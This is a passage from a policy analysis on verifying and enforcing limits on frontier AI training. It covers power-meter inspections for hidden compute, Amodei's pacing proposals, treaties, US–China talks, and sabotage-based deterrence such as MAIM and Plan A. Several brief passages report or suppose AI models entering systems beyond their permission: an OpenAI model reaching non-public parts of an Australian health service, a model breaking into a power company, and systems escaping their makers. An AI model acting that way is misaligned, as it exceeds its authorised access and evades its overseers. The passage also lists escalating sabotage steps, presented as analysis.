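The calculation also assumes that every visit to the right site succeeds, that inspectors know how large the islands are, and that the meters reveal every island at a smaller business. The table shows the results if either of the first two assumptions fails.

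| Operations in the training run | Islands of 16 chips | Visits a year, all assumptions true | Visits a year, half of them fail | Visits a year, island size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |

In a test on real meter data, a very simple check missed 17 to 26 per cent of the islands at smaller businesses. Because there are so many of these businesses, that nearly doubles the number of visits. If half the visits also fail, finding a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 10,000 visits a year. This is still feasible, since American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

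Smaller violations are much harder to find because they need fewer islands. The MIRI agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and on Parshall's assumptions two islands could complete such a run in two years. Inspectors would have to visit about 182,000 of the 235,000 sites for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. (The 3N/k shortcut doesn't work for so few islands.) Random inspections could therefore catch large violations but not enforce the 10²⁴ limit.

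A 95 per cent chance of detection may not be enough to deter cheating. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections: cheating is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). The chance of detection therefore has to be above 90 per cent if the gain from a secret frontier system is nine times the penalty, and above 99 per cent if it is 99 times the penalty. Going from 95 to 99 per cent takes up to about 50 per cent more visits.

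The most important assumption is that inspectors can trust the meters, which is reasonable when a government is checking its own companies. But a government hiding its own project could falsify the records or use generators that are not connected to the grid, which Parshall does not cover. The study is good evidence that a private company would struggle to hide a large training run, but weak evidence that a state would.

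Foreign inspectors would need permission for thousands of visits to private premises. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a legal precedent, since it lets a member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice. But no member has ever used this right (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

### How much a state could hide

Plan A assumes that inspectors would find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project separately estimated that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side of the plan competently. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan also assumes that untrackable compute will take ten years to become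 feasible.

In an online discussion, one critic pointed out that the median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to simulate more than a million human brains by the critic's estimate of the brain's computing power. The critic also asked what would stop a hidden project from rediscovering the banned algorithms. Another participant replied that the 1.5 million figure did not account for the chance of finding the project later.

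Supporters of the plan thought inspectors would very probably find a project of that size eventually, and that by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring would make them confident that none existed. Relying on better lie detectors is speculative. Scher notes that the CIA requires polygraph tests for all its staff, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. The AI Futures Project itself says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it remains very uncertain.

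Plan A's range may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips was 3 per cent of world compute, more than twice the top of that range, and even its lower bound was about 1.3 per cent. But smugglers had several years and faced much weaker controls, and their chips went to many buyers. World compute is also growing quickly, and if it grows tenfold before a deal begins, the 660,000 H100-equivalents already smuggled into China will make up only 0.3 per cent of it. Plan A's estimate is more plausible if governments stop most smuggling well before they sign.

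### Checking limits on research

Limits on research are harder to verify because the early work needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s are more than most people own, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

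A small secret laboratory might have many ideas without knowing which ones matter, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements help much more at large scale. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The laboratory could not easily test its ideas on monitored chips, because inspectors could review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, though they could not review runs on chips they had never found.

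Scher lists 28 methods that could help enforce research limits. Some apply to known AI companies, which could have inspectors on site, as every American nuclear power station has had since 1978. AI could also review a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see the company's secrets. For hidden projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective. Governments could offer informants money, and asylum for them and their families. The American securities regulator already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

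Making the research illegal would also discourage people and investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, depending on how seriously people took enforcement.

Whistleblowers become less useful as AI takes over the research. Suppose each member of a hidden project has an independent 1 per cent chance of informing on it in a given year. A project with 200 people has a 13 per cent chance of staying secret for the year, while one with ten people has a 90 per cent chance. Scher writes that once AI can do all the research, a hidden project will need only compute. But people would object less to strict surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers. Governments could monitor only the systems they knew about, so undeclared data centres remain the hardest problem.

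Who runs the inspections also matters. Scher warns that some of these powers could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, though rewarding whistleblowers carries little of this risk. Overall, Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research.

### What a hidden project could achieve

Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in 740 days. This assumes that they run constantly at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, using a less precise form of arithmetic that is about twice as fast as the one assumed earlier for the MIRI agreement. At the same rate, hidden projects of other sizes would take:

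| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 1 million | 1.5 days | 15 days | 5 months |
| 1.5 million | 1 day | 10 days | 3 months |

The 100,000 in the second row is the top of the range Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out at a single site. A project of that size would pass the MIRI agreement's threshold in under four hours. It would take about five months to reach 10²⁷ operations, the highest cap among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The last two rows show their rough upper bound for today's chips and Plan A's median estimate for a later date. Projects that large would probably need several sites.

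These times are optimistic because the project would also need chips for experiments and for running its AI systems, and failed training runs would add weeks or months.

Under a halt, a hidden project's system could be the most capable AI in the world. Under Plan A, legal developers would have between about 70 and 1,000 times as much compute as the hidden project, so the project would need much better algorithms to compete. If its algorithms improved threefold a year, the historical rate, the project would need about four to six years to match what the whole world's compute could do when the deal began. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate Parshall assumes under strict limits, it would need about 10 to 17 years. A discovery that made learning far more efficient could shorten either period.

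Inspectors would have their best chance of stopping a large project before its chips were running. Training might take only a few months, but the project would first have to acquire the chips, build the cooling and find enough power. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide even 20,000 chips, so inspectors could visit all of them within months. A foreign country would have its own short list of such sites, but its government could refuse the visits, and its rivals would then have to decide whether to treat the refusal as a violation.

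## Enforcement by developers, national law and treaty

Most rules work because the people they bind cooperate. An AI company can hold back its own models, a government can give orders to companies in its territory, and treaty inspectors can inspect wherever their hosts allow. An enforcer closer to a training run can see more of it and stop it sooner, but also tends to have more to gain from letting it continue.

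### Developers

A developer knows more about its own training run than anyone else and can stop it immediately, but competition discourages developers from stopping.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quoted Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off. Another commenter had no idea how anyone would measure a limit on the speed of development. Employees have some power over a company that can't train models without them, but they will lose it as AI takes over more of the research.

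In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry to control the pace together, and the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

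At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test each frontier model.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
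- **A speed limit:** a much stronger model may not help build future frontier models until a waiting period has passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- **Pacing:** the government can block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period matters most if AI research becomes very fast. If AI could build its own successor in 30 days, a company with no waiting rule could produce 12 generations a year. A 14-day wait after each model would reduce that to eight, and a 90-day wait to three. If each generation takes six months anyway, and the previous model continues the research during the wait, neither rule makes much difference.

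Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

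Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. In the model, a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days because its other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this gain. These estimates are very uncertain, and even the two-month delay is short for defenders who need a year to adapt.

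Lifland supports most of the proposals but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an international agreement. Lifland wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

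Amodei replies to such critics that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would delay great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He hopes for a "race to the top" in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes its competitors race harder, and that its safety practices are still woefully inadequate.

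A company that breaks a voluntary promise may face bad publicity or resignations, but an embedded evaluator can't stop its training run. The company may also control what the evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. Anthropic now has public investors to satisfy too, since its shares began trading in November. The companies can't easily make a binding agreement among themselves, because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so they would probably need the government's approval.

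### Regulatory capture and the leaked bill

Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reported an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

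Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. They considered it weaker than the main bill already there, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Amodei's essay, six weeks later, was stricter on three points:

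| | Leaked bill | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | They need no licence. | The government licenses organisations that test models. |
| **Blocking a model** | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. | The government can act against an unacceptable risk, following a defined administrative process. |
| **State laws** | Federal law overrides some of them. | States can go further in most areas. |

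Amodei also wrote that following the new law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. These positions are hard to reconcile with a plan to protect Anthropic from regulation. They don't fully answer Sacks, because large companies can afford audits and licensed testers more easily than small ones. However, the waiting period would burden the leading companies most, since it applies only to models much stronger than earlier ones. The essay is not binding, so the next draft of the bill will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants.

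### What governments can already block

A government can search a company's offices, cut off its electricity and arrest its directors, which no outside evaluator can do. The country's defences against foreigners don't stop its own government from taking these steps, but its legal power to take them depends on the country.

No US federal law requires a licence to train a model. President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes how the government has since moved away from its hands-off policy. But the safety review that Trump revived in June 2026, covered in PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished*, is voluntary.

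The government has still intervened, as with its June ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The European Union also had to seek American permission to use an earlier Mythos model, according to PPC Land. So the executive can interrupt a release without a new law, at least if the company complies. But such interventions depend on whoever is president, and other countries have no say in them.

Some states have gone further, including California, whose SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. The law doesn't let the state block a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By the inspection formula used earlier, a company that could gain $99 million from a violation would be deterred only if its chance of being caught were at least 99 per cent. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator,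 according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress has not enacted the proposal.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators clearer powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also make them restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act mainly regulates models offered in Europe, so it can't stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training a model and using it there.

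China's 2023 measures require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public AI services that could influence opinion. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules, but the measures don't cover research and development that stays inside a company. In practice the Chinese government has power beyond these rules. In 2020 it halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. It could probably stop a training run just as quickly, if it knew about the run and wanted to stop it.

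Several bills before the US Congress would add to the government's powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. A company that released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Because the bill focuses on release, a company could still use an untested model for its own research. Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent such use.

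Amodei also supports three bills aimed at China's supply of chips, none of which limits what American companies may train. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment and press allies to do the same. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to reveal their location.

### The military exemption

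Even if a government can police its companies, there may be nobody to police its own projects. Existing law supports Buterin's warning that governments will exempt their militaries by default. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's rules cover services for the public, so they don't apply to a secret army project. Amodei's principles are written for companies. An evaluator inside Anthropic might see a model that the army buys, but not what the army later does with it on classified computers.

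Secrecy also makes it harder to supervise the government. During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in military spending. When its investigators came across the Manhattan Project, the secretary of war asked him to leave it alone, and he agreed. He learned what the project was for only after he became president in 1945. A legislature today might likewise not find out about a military AI project.

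Armed forces can regulate themselves well when they fear an accident. The US Navy's reactors are exempt from civilian licensing, but the Navy has its own strict regulator and has run them for about seventy years without a reported reactor accident. A similar body could reduce the risk of a misaligned military AI, especially if it could stop a project and its staff didn't report to the project's leaders. Such a body would not reassure neighbouring states, which also have to worry about a military AI that works as intended.

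Buterin's hardware proposal tries to rule out exemptions. Each large AI computer would contain a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies provide new signatures every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one country's computers running while switching off the rest. A military could avoid the lock by using older chips or making its own. The plan would therefore work best against militaries that buy from the same few manufacturers as everybody else.

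### Inspection by consent

A treaty can bind a military, because the government signs for the whole state. An inspection body relies on access to the sites its members have agreed to open and on whatever their intelligence agencies tell it. It usually can't stop a violation itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, reports violations to its members and can refer cases to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto on the Council, so an AI inspectorate that relied on it could not get a penalty imposed on either country.

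New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, shows that two countries can verify limits on each other's weapons without much trust when both want inspection. From 2011 it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. They carried out 328 in all. Inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, while satellites watched the silos and submarine bases without needing permission.

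Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but the United States could no longer check this as thoroughly. The treaty expired in February 2026. It ended because of an unrelated war, although its method of counting warheads still worked.

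The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because inspectors looked for hidden work as well as counting declared equipment. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. These cuts extended the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA monitored declared sites continuously. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the agreement gave the parties up to 24 days to settle the dispute.

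The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. President Trump objected that its limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and restricted inspections in 2021. The agreement was designed to catch Iranian cheating, and even good inspections could not stop a new US administration from withdrawing.

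An AI agreement would have some of the same strengths, because chips, like centrifuges, come from specialised factories and inspectors can count them. But satellites can't count chips inside a building, so an AI agreement would depend more on access than New START did. Uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find long after it has gone, which makes a 24-day delay in access tolerable. Inspectors of AI sites would need access within days, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, and the owner could then copy the model elsewhere and erase the records.

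### A joint international project

Governments could also build advanced AI together, so that nobody has to inspect a rival's project from outside. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. Officials from each member state could see the whole project from inside and stop a training run by vote. Buterin feared that this kind of body would become a minimal world government.

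In 1946 the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. It would keep its own bombs until the controls were working, and no country would be able to veto punishment of a violator. The proposal failed partly because the Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. China might have a similar objection to a joint AI project if American companies kept their best models until the project was running.

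A joint project would also have to be located somewhere, and the host country could expel the foreign staff and keep the computers. The better defended that country was, the less the other members could do. Dividing the equipment between two countries, so that neither half could train a frontier model alone, would reduce this danger but make training slower and more expensive. The project would still need inspectors everywhere else, because members might run their own secret projects. Its main advantage is that members would share the benefits, which would give them less reason to cheat.

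### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, which would have to lead any treaty, have only begun to talk. They held their first AI dialogue under the current arrangement in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold further talks on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China called them the AI Dialogue.

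A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. A warning would also help other countries prepare for a system that had escaped its makers. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents the channel would cover.

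That was still unclear on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The threshold would determine how they handled incidents like one in June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A strict threshold would require a call to Beijing if a model similarly entered a Chinese ministry's computers, while a loose one might leave Beijing to discover the intrusion itself and assume the worst.

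Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only specific example, saying both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described this as separate from the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

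The promise extends one that Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The broader promise would leave fewer weapons under the control of a misaligned system that took over a country. But it would limit how armies use AI without limiting what anyone trains. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check whether a person made a decision or just approved the computer's recommendation.

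At the meeting in Shenzhen, neither the United States nor China offered to restrain its own AI development. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its restrictions on chip sales, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

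Arms control often starts with small steps like these. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons nine years later. If AI capabilities keep doubling every few months, nine years is far too long. The U.S. and Chinese governments could move faster by first agreeing on what counts as an incident, and then exchanging methods for testing models, which they already plan to do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

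### When a party changes its mind

Even a well-designed treaty lasts only as long as its members want it. New START allowed either side to withdraw with three months' notice. A government can also expel the inspectors without waiting, and if its territory is well defended, nobody can force it to readmit them. The other members then have only as long to respond as that government needs to build something dangerous. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb.

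The equivalent time for AI could be much shorter. By Tom Davidson's figures, China has about 8 per cent of world compute. That share of today's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips is about 1.6 million. If each were as powerful as an H100, together they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about nine days. The United States, with 80 per cent, could do it in less than a day. Both countries would need longer to prepare the run and fix problems, but they could do much of that work before expelling anyone.

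Such a run would take a country a full year only if it had no more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents, a fortieth of China's estimated stock. Plan A and other agreements that leave each country with many monitored chips therefore provide good information while they last, but little warning when they end. Countries could instead keep the chips in a neutral country or connect them with cables too slow for training. But a neutral country might not be able to resist pressure from a superpower, and a government that had expelled the inspectors could replace slow cables on its own territory.

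If a country leaves the treaty, the other members could still restart their own projects, stop trading with it and refuse to sell it chips. These threats should discourage a government that is tempted by a modest advantage or fears a race. They are much less likely to stop one that expects a decisive breakthrough or thinks its rivals are about to leave first. A trade embargo takes months or years to do serious damage, and a country that already has its chips can complete a nine-day training run without buying more.

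## Enforcement by threat of force, and its conflict with strong defences

If a government expels the inspectors and an embargo would take too long, other governments can still threaten to destroy its data centres. They would need missiles that get through, a cyberattack that works or an agent inside the building to carry out the threat. Successful hardening stops all of these, so the better a country's defences are, the less outsiders can do to enforce restraint inside it.

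Suppose a forbidden AI project costs a government 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If outsiders have a 90 per cent chance of destroying the project first, the government expects to lose 10 and should not start. If hardening lowers that chance to 30 per cent, the government expects to gain 50. The threat deters the government only if the chance of destruction is above 80 per cent.

Air filters, vaccines and food stocks don't cause this problem, because they protect people but not data centres. Missile shields and secure software protect both. A country could therefore defend its people and deliberately leave its AI industry exposed. Both main proposals for enforcement by force depend on this.

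A government must choose between relying on the threat of sabotage to restrain everyone and racing, as Delaney's two lists of advice in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* show most clearly. For the first strategy, it should build its data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest standard of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and break in. For the second, it should harden its data centres and learn to spread training across many sites.

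Defences weak enough to allow sabotage also make theft easier, because a rival that can ruin a training run can often copy the model too. One defender of the sabotage proposal, commenting on a critical essay, counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the leader's advantage. That argument may reassure two superpowers, but criminals could exploit the same weaknesses.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

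In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a state with the only superintelligence might neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, or might lose control of the system. Its rivals would accept neither risk, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished.

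The sabotage could start with hidden interference in a training run and become more severe if the project continued. Delaney lists the possible steps:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. Deniable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables
3. Repeated assassinations of leading researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. Small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
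6. Nuclear explosions at high altitude, to destroy electronics across the country

Rivals have to be able to tell when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. The main example Hendrycks and his co-authors give is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. At first governments would rely on spies to detect it. Later they could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

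Several measures are meant to keep the conflict small. Governments would say in advance what they object to and how their responses would escalate, so that a rival could back down after a minor attack. Data centres would be located far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. Inspections would reduce the risk of attacking a harmless project by mistake.

A country practising MAIM attacks first to stop something from being built, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on a promise to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM can also work anonymously, because the owner loses the training run whether or not anyone knows who ruined it.

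### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

Radar and satellites detect missile launches, which gives nuclear deterrence an unmistakable signal. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development gives no such signal. A country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. METR thought AI had probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic in 2026, for example, but people were still doing essential parts of the work. A foreign government would have struggled to tell whether the company had crossed a line.

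Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. If statements don't make the line clear, an early act of sabotage can. This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is vague. But automated research is harder to detect than a blackout, because it takes a very good spy to tell it from ordinary programming.

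MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a circular problem. The threat is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but a government needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. That would be much closer to blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

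Critics also doubt that there would be enough time to act. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could draw the line earlier if those projections turned out to be wrong. Davidson and Houlden's forecasts are consistent with both views. Even a process lasting several months could be half over before a foreign government was sure it had begun.

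### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Sabotage may only delay a determined country. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts the run. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An attack that disabled 11 per cent of a project's chips would lengthen a 100-day training run to about 112 days. To extend the run to a year, attackers would have to disable about 73 per cent of the chips.

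MIRI's author also took part in exercises in which players acted as the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The author had not seen even physical strikes stop development completely. This is weak evidence, because there were few exercises and the players were guessing at what sabotage could do.

A slowdown is still useful, especially if it gives defenders months to adapt. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage makes the most dangerous methods riskier and more expensive even if a country won't give up. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model in its weapons. Hardening offers limited protection against this, since a bluff can create the same fear without a break-in.

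More damaging attacks could start a war. The United States said in 2018 that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently severe non-nuclear attack, and Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A country could also use that fear to protect its project by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, while hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this alternative to MAIM risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM if governments can't agree on red lines.

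Hardening could therefore defeat the scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening would be difficult at present, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and protecting them would slow the developer down. But hardening is meant to change these conditions, and training across many small sites may also become easier.

They also answer that a country that hardened its project despite repeated warnings would confirm its hostile intentions, and rivals could then justifiably consider stronger action. This makes a defensive measure a reason to attack. Sometimes the suspicion would be right, but a government might also protect its data centres because it feared thieves or an attack on its economy. That government would face a severe form of Jervis's security dilemma, because the protection it needed against theft would risk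 provoking a war.

Delaney estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would delay American AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then sabotage the project, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The last two are linked, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. In any case, a threat with a one in four chance of restraining the leading country is a weak basis for stability.

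MIRI suggests moving the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe those more easily than automated research, and sabotaging a chip factory causes a longer delay than corrupting a training run. But the threat would then cover much harmless computing, and a country would still have to leave its factories vulnerable to attack.

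### Data centres in the rival's reach

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), for which the United States and China would deliberately make their data centres easy to destroy. Tom Davidson describes the arrangement in Forethought's essay on the plan:

1. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach. China puts its own in Canada, within America's.
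2. American chips keep working only if they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need such messages from the United States.
3. If one country detects that the other has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres.
4. The other country can then do the same.

The threat is meant to make a secret intelligence explosion pointless even though the deal lets compute build up.

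Moving the data centres to Mongolia and Canada partly resolves the conflict with hardening, because the United States and China can keep missile shields over their cities while their AI remains exposed. But the host countries would have to accept foreign data centres that a superpower might bomb. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes the software developer Kyle Corbitt, who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there on the grounds that Canada was a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't expect getting agreement to be especially difficult if the economics are good. Even if they agreed, neither host could fully defend its own territory without weakening the threat of force.

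Countries would also have to leave much more than data centres open to attack. If chip factories survived, a country could soon rebuild its computing power, and if its robots survived, they could rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the other country can easily destroy. Davidson says the zones would eventually contain most of the physical economy, so each country could lose it within hours, even while safe from invasion.

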